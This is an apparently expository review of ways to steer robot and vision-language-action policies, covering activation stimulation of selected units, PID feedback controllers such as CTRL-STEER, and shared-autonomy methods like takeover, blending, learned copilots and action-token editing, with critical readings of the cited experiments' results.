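Changing the number added to a policy's activations can change which behaviour it produces, as well as how strong the behaviour is. A LessWrong post, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect coloured keys in a maze. The experimenter added the same number to every activation in one layer. With nothing added, the agent went for the blue key first in 93 percent of runs. At +4.8 it went for the green key in 94 percent, and at −5.8 for the red key in 52 percent. In an earlier layer, +0.30 sent it to the red key in 75 percent of runs, and at +0.40 it started collecting the gem in some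 runs. According to the post, it is hard to predict which value leads to which target. A person would therefore get more use out of four buttons, each set to a tested value, than out of a slider.

Overwriting isn't the only way to apply a value. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, multiply a feature by a factor $\alpha$, so that 0 removes it, 1 leaves it alone, and anything above 1 amplifies it. The three options differ most when the activation is small:

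| Activation before the edit | Overwrite with 1 | Add 0.8 | Multiply by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.4 | 3 |

Multiplying a feature's activation has no effect when the feature is inactive, so it is useful for exaggerating something the policy is already doing, such as lifting an object higher. A brake has to work even when the policy would not otherwise brake, so it requires overwriting the activation or adding to it.

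### Keys, and how a behaviour ends

In Policy Dissection's interface, each key starts one behaviour. According to metadriverse's documentation, Cassie has keys for forward, left, right, stop, crouch, tiptoe, jump and backflip, plus one that resets the simulation. In the car, A and D change lanes, S brakes, and W selects lane following. Lane following has no entry in the map because it is the default behaviour, in which the policy drives with nothing overwritten.

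Li and colleagues end a behaviour when the person presses another key or when the stimulation reaches a preset length. Releasing the key does not end it, so a driver who taps the brake and then looks away leaves the brake on until someone presses W. One tap covers a whole manoeuvre, which keeps the person's workload low, but the person has to remember which key they last pressed.

An alternative is to stimulate only while the person holds the key down. This is probably safer for braking and turning, because control returns to the policy when a distracted or absent operator lets go of the key. It would be a poor choice for a backflip, where releasing the key slightly early could end the stimulation halfway through take-off.

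A new key also cancels the old one, so a user can't brake and change lanes at once by pressing two keys. The students wanted to do both in heavy traffic, so they added two combined keys to the map. The entries for these keys show how easily a map can go wrong. The original brake key writes −20 into unit 249, but the combined keys write −20 into unit 20. The students don't explain the change, and it may be a mistake. They also say the car slows down before changing lanes, but entries in this map have no timing, so both units get their values at once. A combined key needs its own tests even if each part works alone.

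### The backflip

Li and colleagues build a behaviour from several units by describing it as a set of changes in kinematic attributes and stimulating the unit matched to each. They describe a backflip as an increase in height, pitch (the nose-up or nose-down angle of the body) and knee force, so the backflip key stimulates three units together.

If one knee pushes harder than the other, the robot leaves the ground with a sideways twist. Li and colleagues suggest cancelling the twist with a fourth unit related to roll. A fixed value for that unit can only cancel the typical twist. If the left knee pushes harder on one attempt and the right knee on the next, the same correction will reduce the twist on one attempt and increase it on the other.

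The last setting is the end time, which the experimenters chose by hand so that the robot wouldn't go on flipping. Their model of stimulation says that holding a unit at $v$ changes its attribute at a steady rate $f(v)$:

$$s(t_1) = s(t_0) + f(v)\,(t_1 - t_0)$$

Once the robot is in the air, its feet have nothing to push against, so its total spin is fixed at take-off, and it can only turn faster or slower by tucking or stretching its legs. If holding the unit instead kept the robot turning at 8 radians per second throughout the flip, a full turn would take 0.79 seconds, and holding it 0.04 seconds too long would over-rotate the robot by 18 degrees. The end time probably matters more for the landing than for the angle, because control of the units has to return to the policy before the feet touch down, or the robot will push off again.

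Counting the roll unit, the recipe has four strengths and one end time. Five candidate values for each would give 3,125 combinations, too many to try by watching the robot, so a recipe found this way is unlikely to be the best one. The recipe for jumping is shorter, with only knee torque, forward speed and a preset length, so that one press gives one jump. Metadriverse's documentation recommends switching to tiptoe before jumping because the robot then jumps further. Pressing the jump key ends the tiptoe stimulation, but the body is still high, so the jump starts from a raised position.

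| Setting | How Li and colleagues chose it |
|---|---|
| Units | Frequency match, after a person described the behaviour as changes in attributes |
| Sign | Phase difference between unit and attribute |
| Strength | Usually by trying values and watching |
| Extra units (roll, pitch) | To cancel side effects |
| End time for the jump and backflip | By hand |

### The stop

The stop key for the four-legged A1 robot pushes the speed unit down and also stimulates the pitch unit that guards against a forward flip. Some simple mechanics shows why fixed values run into trouble here. Suppose the robot's centre of mass is at a height $h$ above the ground and a distance $d$ behind the front feet. On a downward slope of angle $\theta$, the robot starts to tip when its deceleration exceeds

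$$a_{\max} = g\left(\frac{d}{h}\cos\theta - \sin\theta\right).$$

With $h = 0.30$ m and $d = 0.18$ m, the limit is 5.9 m/s² on flat ground and 2.2 m/s² on a 20-degree slope. Braking at 4 m/s² looks safe on flat ground but would flip this robot on the slope. Leaning back helps because it moves the centre of mass away from the front feet, which increases $d$. However, the slope requires more lean than flat ground does, so a fixed value for the pitch unit can't be right for both.

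A cautious experimenter would set the strength for the steepest slope the robot will meet and accept slow stops everywhere else. Alternatively, a program could adjust the strength as the robot moves.

### Feedback

The standard way to do that is a proportional-integral-derivative controller, or PID controller. At every time step the program measures the attribute, subtracts it from the target to get an error $e_t$, and computes the stimulation:

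$$v_t = K_P\,e_t + K_I \sum_{\tau \le t} e_\tau + K_D\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

The first term applies a stronger correction the further the robot is from the target. The second grows for as long as an error persists, so it can overcome a policy that keeps acting against the correction. The third depends on how the error is changing and reduces the correction when the error is already shrinking. A person chooses the three gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$.

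Suppose a robot is at a heading of 10 degrees and should turn to 30, so the error is 20. The error was 22 one step earlier, a change of −2, and all the errors, including this one, total 100. Multiplying the error, the total and the change by gains of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.2 gives 2.0, 1.0 and −0.4, so the program sets the unit's value to 2.6. The first term shrinks as the robot approaches 30 degrees, and the program recalculates the stimulation at each step, so the person only has to set the heading.

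Li and colleagues used a PID controller to turn the ANYmal robot automatically by stimulating its yaw unit. They compared this with the ordinary set-up, in which a PID controller sets the policy's turning-rate command. Stimulation responded slightly more slowly when the target changed, but both methods followed the target smoothly, so a unit can replace a command input inside a feedback loop.

The linear-probe method of Buurmeijer and colleagues also uses feedback, but it corrects the activations before the policy acts, whereas a PID controller corrects the result after the robot moves. The probe is faster, but the PID controller detects when the body doesn't do what the activations predict. The budget in Policy Gradient Steering uses no feedback because it fixes the steering strength in advance.

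### Fixed values in a robot arm

The largest comparison of fixed and adjustable strength uses imitation-trained vision-language-action models. It builds on the work of Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. They found their units without recording any behaviour. In each layer of such a model, one part of the network outputs a sum of fixed vectors $w_i$, each multiplied by the activation of one unit:

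$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

Because the model was built from a language model, the researchers could pass $w_i$ through the output layer to see which words it makes more likely. For one unit, these words included "slow", "slowest" and "calm". They grouped units with similar words, then set every activation $f_i(x)$ in a group to the same fixed number. Cassie's walking policy has no vocabulary, so its units can't be interpreted this way.

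The simulation experiments used OpenVLA on ten long tasks, stimulating groups of 10 or 20 units at strengths from 2 to 20. Stimulating the "fast" units moved the arm 27.73 percent further on average than stimulating the "slow" units. The gap reached 148.54 percent in the best configuration, but the smallest effect size was slightly negative, meaning the slow units moved the arm marginally more. Because both models were stimulated, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from speeding up and how much from slowing down.

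The depth of the units mattered too. Units related to "up" produced an average displacement of 0.098 when chosen from all layers, 0.086 when chosen from the later half, and only 0.007 when chosen from the earlier half.

On a physical UR5 arm, they tested a related model, $\pi_0$-FAST, after fine-tuning it on demonstrations at low, medium and high lifting heights, and on others at slow, medium and fast speeds. None of the demonstrations were labeled for height or speed. For each control, they set six units to 10 and recorded ten runs. The "low" units produced the lowest lifts and the "slow" units the slowest movements, and both had a stronger effect than adding the corresponding word to the instruction. The "high" units, the "fast" units and six random units had little effect.

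To compare all versions of the model fairly, the researchers ran them side by side on the same observations but let the arm carry out only the unstimulated model's actions. The speed figures therefore measure how slowly the stimulated model proposed to move, from positions that the unstimulated arm had reached. The project page, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision Language Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025), describes the arm itself completing its task more slowly with the "slow" units on and faster with the "fast" ones on, but the measurements make the second claim look doubtful.

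Häon and colleagues also warn that a group of units can mix "slow and careful" behavior with "slow and stuck" behavior. Task success rate distinguishes between the two, but average speed doesn't.

### CTRL-STEER

Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured both. Their method, CTRL-STEER, replaces the fixed number with one that a PID controller updates at every step. They selected ten units in OpenVLA whose words relate to up, down, left, right, forward and backward. The controller, with gains of 4.0, 0.5 and 1.0, computes one strength for all ten units and keeps it between 0 and 20. The target is twice the gripper's starting height for height steering and 30 cm/s for speed steering.

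They also trained a second controller by reinforcement learning, starting from the PID controller's outputs. It sets each of the ten units separately, and its reward combines height or speed with finishing the task. Its inputs are the ten activations, their latest change, its own previous output and the time elapsed. It doesn't receive the measured height or speed, so its information about how the arm is moving has to come from the activations.

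The main test covers four sets of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The table gives averages over the four sets, with fixed strengths of 5, 10 and 20 for comparison.

| Method | Success, steering height | Mean height | Success, steering speed | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 71.37% | 0.792 m | 71.37% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Fixed, 5 | 70.75% | 0.791 m | 71.63% | 14.4 cm/s |
| Fixed, 10 | 71.25% | 0.790 m | 57.88% | 14.1 cm/s |
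| Fixed, 20 | 27.37% | 0.756 m | 1.8% | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID controller | 71% | 0.791 m | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Learned controller | 73.88% | 0.787 m | 76.12% | 14.2 cm/s |

Strong fixed stimulation disrupted the tasks, making the arm lift a mug so high that it hit the top of the microwave in one task and knock over or drop things in others. Babu and colleagues conclude that feedback improves the trade-off between steering and success, but their two controllers may have kept the success rate up by steering very little. Both left the arm at about the same average height and speed as no steering, and a fixed strength of 5 balanced steering and success about as well as the PID controller.

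Averages can hide an effect because the arm has to come down to grasp objects and slow down to handle them. Babu and colleagues therefore also report the 95th percentile of height, which reflects the highest parts of each run. It averaged 0.905 m without steering and 0.899 m with the learned controller, so the controller did not raise the arm in those parts either.

Another of their measures adds up the height above a threshold over the whole run. This total can be misleading because a robot that fails keeps going until time runs out, which gives it longer to accumulate height. They also tested a second model, X-VLA, on one set of tasks. A fixed strength of 20 nearly quadrupled the total, from 162 to 627, even though the mean and 95th-percentile heights both fell. Success dropped from 59 to 25 percent, and longer failed runs would explain the increase.

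Given its ambitious targets, the controller should have had a much larger effect under the printed formula than it did. If the arm starts at 1 m and stays there, the error is 1 m at every step. The first term contributes 4, the second adds another 0.5 per step, and the strength reaches its limit of 20 after about 32 steps. If the sum covers only the last 20 steps, which is the control horizon the paper states, the strength levels off at 14. For speed, with the error in cm/s, it would reach 20 almost at once. Yet a fixed strength of 20 reduced success to 1.8 percent, while success with the PID controller was 72.5 percent. Either the controller in the experiments used different units of measurement or a different rule, or its ten units have much less influence than those in the fixed method. The last explanation is plausible because the list includes both "up" and "down", and raising both by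 the same amount would not clearly make the arm rise.

The learned controller also had higher success, by 2.5 points when steering height and 4.75 points when steering speed. With 20 runs for each of 40 tasks, the difference between two methods has a standard error of roughly 2.2 points from chance alone, so the gain for height could well be noise, while the gain for speed is harder to dismiss. But Babu and colleagues trained a separate controller for each task and rewarded it for finishing, so it may have learned to help the model with that task. They could check this by training a controller with no reward for height or speed.

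Starting from the PID controller's outputs seems to help. In the main text, success fell from 75 to 65 percent without this start, while the appendix results for the four sets of tasks average 76.1 percent with it and 71.0 percent without it. The appendix averages suggest that a controller trained from scratch succeeds about as often as the unsteered model.

The evidence for actual steering is better on a different set of simulated tasks, based on BridgeData V2:

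| Method | Mean speed | Success, steering speed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 16.93 cm/s | 40% |
| Fixed, 20 | 25.18 cm/s | 14.9% |
| PID controller | 18.90 cm/s | 45.8% |
| Learned controller | 21.38 cm/s | 48.9% |

Here the learned controller made the arm 26 percent faster, about half the speedup from strong fixed stimulation, and the success rate rose. Steering height also worked, with the area above the threshold rising from 39 to 48. Longer failed runs probably don't explain this increase, because the success rate also rose, from 40 to 47.6 percent. The comparison lacks a moderate fixed strength. If a value of 10 also gave 21 cm/s without lowering the success rate, the feedback would be unnecessary.

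Feedback adds little computing time to each step. A step took 0.187 seconds without steering, 0.202 with the PID controller and 0.209 with the learned one. Training a controller for every task takes far more computing time, and Babu and colleagues list it among the method's limitations.

### Signs of a badly set control

Saturation is easy to detect in a recording. If the units in the next layer stay at −1 or 1 while the robot's surroundings change, the value is too large. A feedback controller can also saturate when its computed output exceeds its limit, and its sum of errors then keeps growing. With CTRL-STEER's gains, an error of 1 that lasts 200 steps raises the second term to 100. If the arm then overshoots by 1, the controller will keep pushing at full strength for about another 150 steps. The usual remedy is to stop summing errors while the output is at its limit, but the printed formula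 doesn't include it.

Oscillation comes from correcting too much. If each correction removes a fraction $k$ of the heading error, an error of 20 degrees develops like this:

| $k$ | Error over the first steps |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20, 10, 5, 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 20, −10, 5, −2.5 |
| 2.5 | 20, −30, 45, −67.5 |

The second robot swings from side to side before it settles, and the third swings ever more widely. Any delay between stimulation and movement lowers the value of $k$ at which the swinging starts. A legged robot also sways with every step, so the experimenter should compare the swings with those of normal walking before attributing them to the controller. A person tapping the left and right keys in turn can cause the same swings without any controller.

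Falls should be counted across stimulation strengths, slopes and speeds, because a control can work well in the middle of its range and fail at the edge. The count should also include falls in the seconds after stimulation ends, when the policy has to recover from a posture it may never have encountered in training. Metadriverse's documentation for the four-legged robot advises users to avoid running it fast. It would be better for the program to block stop commands above a tested speed, or to slow the robot in stages.

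The unit returns to normal as soon as the stimulation ends, but the robot stays wherever the stimulation has put it. The A1 policy's input covers only its last three sensor readings, so the manoeuvre drops out of the input within a few steps, though the body may take much longer to recover. Buurmeijer and colleagues point out that later interventions can't undo a choice the robot has already carried out, such as which object it picked up.

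A robot can also get stuck. When Jin and colleagues replaced one layer of OpenVLA with an imperfect reconstruction, failed runs typically ended with the arm almost motionless. The camera image therefore stayed the same, and the model kept choosing the same tiny actions. Their edit stayed on throughout, but even a temporary stop key could leave a robot similarly stuck if the policy has never learned to start from a standstill. To detect this, the experimenter can rerun an episode with and without the key press and measure how long the robot takes to return to its normal gait after the key's effect should have ended.

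## Sharing control at the level of actions

Every control described so far requires access to the policy's activations. A person can also change the actions that the policy outputs, without access to its internals. Researchers usually call this shared autonomy, and they call the person the pilot and the assisting program the copilot. *Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning* (Reddy, 2018) traces the idea to a remote-controlled manipulator that Ray Goertz developed in 1949.

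### Taking over

In a takeover, the person's command replaces the policy's action completely. At each time step, a program checks whether the person is pushing the joystick. If so, the robot executes the person's command; otherwise, it executes the policy's action. The policy keeps receiving live observations, so it can continue from wherever the person leaves the robot.

Takeover gives the person full authority, which matters most when the policy is badly wrong. But while the person is in charge, the robot doesn't benefit from the policy's skill. The action can also jump at the handover. If the policy steers at 0.0 and the person at 0.6, the steering changes by 0.6 within one time step. In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and Admoni (2026) had people correct a robot to collect training data. They found that mixing the person's action with the policy's made these transitions 57 percent smoother than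 full takeover did.

### Blending two commands

Blending executes a weighted average of the person's action $a_h$ and the policy's action $a_p$:

$$a = w\,a_h + (1-w)\,a_p$$

If the person steers at 0.6, the policy steers at 0.0, and the person's weight $w$ is 0.25, the car steers at $0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.75 \times 0.0 = 0.15$. To make the car steer at 0.6, the person would have to command 2.4. If the steering wheel stops at 1, the most they can make the car steer is 0.25. A low weight protects the car from a clumsy driver, but it also stops a good driver from making a sharp turn that the policy doesn't make.

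Blending works well when the two commands are similar, but it can fail badly when there are two good options. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, the person steers right at +0.5 and the policy steers left at −0.5. With equal weights the car steers at 0 and hits the obstacle, although either command alone would have avoided it. If the car needs to steer at 0.3 or more to either side to avoid the obstacle, every value of $w$ between 0.2 and 0.8 causes a crash, so blending is safe only when either the person or the policy has close to full control.

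Trautman's *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) proved more generally that linear blending is suboptimal when the person or the program has several good options. The experiments in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) produced such collisions with a simulated robot arm, even when the simulated person was almost perfect. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) still lists blending among the most widely used methods, but warns that two safe commands can combine into an unsafe one.

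### Early learned copilots

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided averaging by choosing among whole actions. Their copilot learns a value $Q(a)$ for each available action, which estimates the future reward if the robot takes it. It subtracts the value of the worst action to get $Q'(a)$, and accepts every action that satisfies

$$Q'(a) \ge (1-\tau)\,Q'(a^*),$$

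where $a^*$ is the best action and $\tau$ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. The robot then executes the acceptable action closest to the person's. If the best action is worth 10 points more than the worst and $\tau$ is 0.6, the copilot accepts anything worth at least 4 points more than the worst. At $\tau = 0$ it accepts only the best action, and at $\tau = 1$ it accepts everything, so the person has full control.

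Twelve people tested the copilot on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a small spacecraft between two flags. The copilot didn't receive the position of the flags. With its help, every player landed successfully more often and crashed less. Players and copilot together also succeeded more often than the copilot alone, though they crashed more. In a smaller test, four people had to land a real drone on a pad with its camera facing an object that only the person knew. The researchers set $\tau$ to 1 whenever the person pressed a key and to 0 otherwise, which under the formula means that the person took over whenever they pressed a key.

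Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, extended learned assistance to continuous commands. Their copilot outputs a residual action $a_r$, a correction that the program adds to the person's command:

$$a = a_h + a_r$$

Training looks for the smallest corrections that keep the expected reward $J$ above a threshold $d$:

$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\big[\|a_r\|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J > d$$

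The reward covers only goals that any pilot would share, mainly avoiding crashes. Without the preference for small corrections, a copilot could earn the reward by cancelling everything the person does. Adding corrections also works with a frozen policy in the person's place, as when a learned controller corrects the actions of a policy that flies quadrotors.

The copilot needs millions of practice steps, far more than people can supply, so Schaff and Walter trained it with networks that imitated novice players. With its help, sixteen new players then landed successfully in 90 percent of attempts on average. But preventing crashes is easier than achieving the goal. When one of the imitation networks flew instead of a person, the copilot cut crashes from 99.6 to 1.5 percent, but the success rate stayed at 0.3 percent.

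### Moving a command towards likely actions

The swerving problem also arises in training. Yoneda (2024) points out in *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* that if some expert drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a network that minimises squared error will learn the average and head straight for the obstacle. A generative model avoids this by learning the whole range of expert actions, so it can swerve left or right.

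Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, use a diffusion model to correct a person's command. To train it, they add random noise to recorded expert actions, and the network learns to remove the noise. Repeated denoising can turn pure noise into a plausible action for the robot's current state. To keep the person's intention, the copilot starts from the person's command and adds only part of the noise:

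$$\tilde a = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\;a_h + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the copilot adds more noise. The network then removes the noise step by step, and the robot executes the resulting action.

In a simple example, half of the experts swerve at −0.5 and half at +0.5, and the person commands +0.5. For an ideal diffusion model, the chance that the robot still swerves to the person's side is:

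| $\bar\alpha$ | Chance of swerving to the person's side |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| near 0 | 50% |

The robot never steers straight ahead, because no expert did. But with too much noise the copilot ignores the person's choice of side, and with too little it barely corrects a bad command. Yoneda and colleagues found the same trade-off in their experiments, where success rose with noise up to a point and then fell.

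Seventeen people tried this copilot on Lunar Lander, and it raised their success rate from 2 to 32 percent. Part of that gain may have little to do with sharing control, because the copilot landed at the right place in 27 percent of attempts even when the pilot was a program that never issued a command. The evidence from a physical robot arm is more convincing, although the task was easier. Fourteen people used a game controller to place a disc on one of two posts, and the copilot raised their success rate from 89 to 100 percent and cut the average time from 209 to 144 steps.

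Removing noise in many steps is slow. *FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces the diffusion model with one that removes it in a single step, which is fast enough for real-time use.

*Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared diffusion-based and residual copilots on precise assembly tasks. Its residual copilot trained in simulation with a stand-in for the human operator that replayed short pieces from less than five minutes of recorded commands. The table gives average progress in threading a nut onto a bolt, where 1 means finished.

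| Simulated operator | No copilot | Diffusion copilot, expert data | Residual copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays recorded human commands | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Network imitating the recordings | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Expert with random errors | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Expert with delays | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Expert | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.74 |

The diffusion copilot helped the weakest operators and made the expert much worse. The residual copilot was better in four of the five rows, though it had an advantage in the first row because it had trained with that operator. Sixteen people also tested the residual copilot on a physical arm. Only four of them, all experienced operators, did the nut-threading task, where it improved success by up to 30 percent.

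### SAPS: steering a robot arm with a joystick

The copilots above need training. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether simple takeover and blending work with an existing vision-language-action model, $\pi_{0.5}$, the robot-arm model from earlier sections. Each action contains three numbers for moving the gripper, three for rotating it and one for opening or closing it. The model has full control while the joystick is idle. When the person pushes it, one of three rules sets the person's weight $w$ for the first six numbers: takeover ($w = 1$), equal blending ($w = 0.5$), or a weight based on how well the person's command agrees with the model's.

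The agreement rule uses the cosine $c$ of the angle between the commands, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. Written for the person's weight, it is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{6c}}.$$

| Angle between the commands | $c$ | Person's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.002 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.5 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.95 |
| 180° | −1 | 0.998 |

A person who pushes directly against the model gets nearly full control. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the rule doesn't remove the obstacle problem. If the model moves 45 degrees to the left of an obstacle and the person pushes 45 degrees to the right, the commands are at right angles, so they get equal weight and the gripper goes straight at the obstacle. The rule also makes it hard to slow the arm down. Because the weights depend only on direction, a gentle push in the direction the arm is already moving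 gets almost no weight, and the arm continues at the model's speed.

Fourteen people tested the rules on two simulated tasks, putting cups on plates and objects in drawers. Thirteen of them also used a physical arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup, watching through a webcam. They did each task three times with each method. Times are averages over successful attempts, and "input" is the share of time the person spent giving commands.

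| Method | Success, simulation | Time | Input | Success, physical arm | Time | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 13.3 s | 0% | 8.3% | 44.8 s | 0% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 23.2 s | 100% | 34.5% | 42.4 s | 100% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 21.4 s | 32% | 77.4% | 37.8 s | 44% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 17.8 s | 47% | 64.3% | 34.4 s | 45% |
| Agreement rule | 75.0% | 20.3 s | 43% | 67.2% | 36.1 s | 43% |

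On the physical arm, people succeeded about twice as often with each of the three ways of sharing control as they did alone, and they gave less than half the input. The model could hardly do these tasks by itself, so the results show how well people can correct a policy that is failing. In simulation, equal blending didn't improve success. One of the tasks required a long movement in the opposite direction to the model's, and opposite commands of the same size cancel out when they are weighted equally.

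For experienced operators, sharing control mainly saved time and effort. On ten simulated tasks with moved objects or changed instructions, the model alone succeeded in 15.0 percent of attempts and an expert alone in 98.8 percent. With shared control, 92.6 to 97.4 percent of attempts succeeded, but the expert gave commands in only 10.8 to 30.0 percent of time steps. Successful attempts took 11 to 13 seconds instead of 46.

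Zhou and colleagues also compared the agreement rule with two methods that steer a smaller diffusion policy while it generates its actions. Across 34 simulated skills, the policy alone succeeded in 45 percent of attempts, the two steering methods in 66 and 80 percent, and the agreement rule in 93 percent. A person made corrections throughout each attempt with the agreement rule, so these results don't show that correcting actions is better than steering inside a policy.

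### Some people prefer to keep control

Most participants liked the help. After using the physical arm, none of the 13 ranked working alone first, and all three rules lowered their average workload rating. In simulation, equal blending raised the average rating slightly, from 49.0 to 53.1 out of 100.

An experienced robot operator with quadriplegia, who used shoulder movements to operate large joysticks, ranked the methods differently. On the physical arm, shared control cut his completion time by 15.5 percent without changing his success rate. In simulation, it made him faster and more successful. He still ranked working alone first in both settings, and on the physical arm he rated its workload at 27.5, compared with 36.7 to 44.2 for the shared methods. Zhou and colleagues suggest that his expertise explains this preference. He also had no training with the shared methods.

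He is only one person, but his preference fits an earlier result that Zhou and colleagues cite. In a 2017 study by Gopinath and colleagues with 17 participants, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, some users chose to keep control rather than get the best task performance. Success rates alone are therefore a poor guide to how much help a person wants. An adjustable setting, like the tolerance in Reddy and colleagues' copilot, would let users decide.

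### Editing action tokens

*Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) describes a method that falls between action-level and representation-level control. It works on $\pi_0$-FAST, which generates each short movement as a sequence of tokens. As in a language model, each token depends on those before it. The first tokens describe the broad shape of the movement and later ones add detail.

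A person presses one of six keys, for left, right, forward, back, up or down. A program turns the key into a velocity for the gripper, then into joint velocities:

$$\dot q = J(q)^{\dagger}\,v$$

The matrix $J(q)$ converts joint velocities to gripper velocity in the arm's current posture, and its pseudoinverse $J(q)^{\dagger}$ converts gripper velocity to joint velocities. The program turns the joint velocities into tokens and substitutes the first few for the model's own. The model then completes the sequence. The person edits outputs, as in action-level control, but the frozen network continues computing from the edit, as it does after stimulation.

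In a test with four blocks, replacing one token sent the arm to the intended block in 38 percent of attempts, and replacing two did so in all of them. Replacing more than two made the arm's path less direct. Replacing two tokens later in the sequence, where tokens encode only details, affected the arm's direction much less.

Seven people then used the keys on two household tasks. In the first, the arm had to put a toy banana in a drawer and close the drawer. Success rose from 10.0 to 72.5 percent, and the median time fell from 74 to 42 seconds. In the second, the arm had to swap two sponges using a spare plate, which took three moves. The average share of these moves completed rose from 16.7 to 93.8 percent. The model has no memory of earlier steps, so the person had to keep track of which sponge went where.

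Chan and Kao noticed that the arm closed the drawer gently, although each key stands for a fixed speed. They believe that driving the arm directly with the same keys would have slammed the drawer. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Without a comparison with takeover or blending, it is hard to say how much the token editing adds.

### What these methods need

None of these methods needs to read or change activations, so they can work with policies whose interior is inaccessible. Their other requirements differ:

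| Method | Needed besides the person's command |
|---|---|
| Takeover or blending | The policy's action at each time step |
| Nearest acceptable action | A learned value for every available action |
| Generative correction | Expert demonstrations and a model trained on them |
| Residual correction | A reward, and simulated operators for training |
| Token editing | A model that writes actions as tokens, and access to the sequence |

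All of these methods need a person who can give a meaningful command in the robot's action space, directly or through a simple translation. For an arm with several joints, the person only has to say where the gripper should go, and the joint commands can be computed from that using the matrix $J$. A walking robot has no equally simple translation, because its legs have to keep it balanced as well as move it. The G1's 12 joint targets also change too fast to set by hand.

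A generative copilot could turn meaningless leg commands into plausible walking, but the commands would still carry no information about what the person wanted. Yoneda and colleagues also assume that the demonstrations include the behaviour the person intends. If the robot only walked upright in the demonstrations, the copilot would tend to correct a crouch into upright walking.

Action-level control can still go further than this suggests. An engineer could design a crouch key that adds a fixed pattern to the frozen policy's joint targets: tilt the thighs forward by an angle $\theta$, bend the knees by $2\theta$, and adjust the ankles to keep the feet flat. If the thigh and shin each have length $L$, the body drops by

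$$2L\,(1-\cos\theta),$$

or 8 centimetres for $L = 0.3$ m and $\theta = 30°$. The policy's own action would still be part of the sum, so it might keep the robot balanced, though it might also straighten the legs again. A turn would be harder to design this way, because the legs have to do different things at different moments in the stride. For crouching, the fixed pattern is the comparison that a stimulated unit should have to beat.

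## People compared: stimulating units against driving directly

Li and colleagues seem to have run the only experiment in which people controlled the same trained policy both by stimulating its units and by taking over its actions. They ran it in a driving simulator, where taking over is easy. They also had people steer a four-legged robot around obstacles and used an automatic controller to test how precisely stimulating a unit can turn a robot.

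### The driving experiment

The simulated car had to reach a destination. Its policy received 240 laser-style readings of the distance to nearby objects, up to 50 metres away, along with the car's state and the positions of the next checkpoints. Li and colleagues trained the policy on 50 maps with about two other cars each and no obstacles. The 20 test maps were new and harder, with about six other cars each, plus traffic cones and broken-down vehicles on the road.

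They trained policies with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and SAC (soft actor-critic). Five people with driving licences then helped these policies through the test maps. In the takeover condition, a person who intervened had to control the steering and throttle throughout the intervention. In the stimulation condition, the person pressed a key to change lanes, brake or return to lane following.

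The success rate is the share of drives in which the car arrives. Cost is the number of time steps in which the car is colliding with a vehicle, an obstacle or the sidewalk. Human involvement is the number of time steps in which the person presses a stimulation key or uses the steering, throttle or brake. Cost and involvement are averages per drive.

| Who drives | Human involvement | Cost | Success rate |
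|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 405.57 ± 94.79 | 0.47 ± 0.24 | 0.95 ± 0.03 |
| PPO policy alone | none | 3.37 ± 2.01 | 0.75 ± 0.03 |
| PPO policy and takeover | 30.58 ± 0.18 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |
| PPO policy and stimulation | 2.55 ± 0.35 | 0.05 ± 0.08 | 0.95 ± 0.02 |
| SAC policy alone | none | 5.75 ± 0.25 | 0.75 ± 0.12 |
| SAC policy and takeover | 26.52 ± 1.58 | 0.42 ± 0.32 | 0.90 ± 0.00 |
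| SAC policy and stimulation | 2.85 ± 0.22 | 0.80 ± 0.14 | 0.95 ± 0.03 |

Stimulation and takeover both made the two policies much safer and more successful. With the PPO policy, stimulation did better than takeover on every measure. A cost of 0.05 means the car was in collision for one time step in 20 drives. Li and colleagues highlight this result in their introduction, citing a 95 percent success rate and "almost zero cost".

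The results for the SAC policy don't support the second half of that claim. Stimulation again got more cars to their destination, but with almost twice as much collision time as takeover. The average cost across the two policies is 0.37 with takeover and 0.43 with stimulation, so the experiment gives no general reason to think that stimulation is safer.

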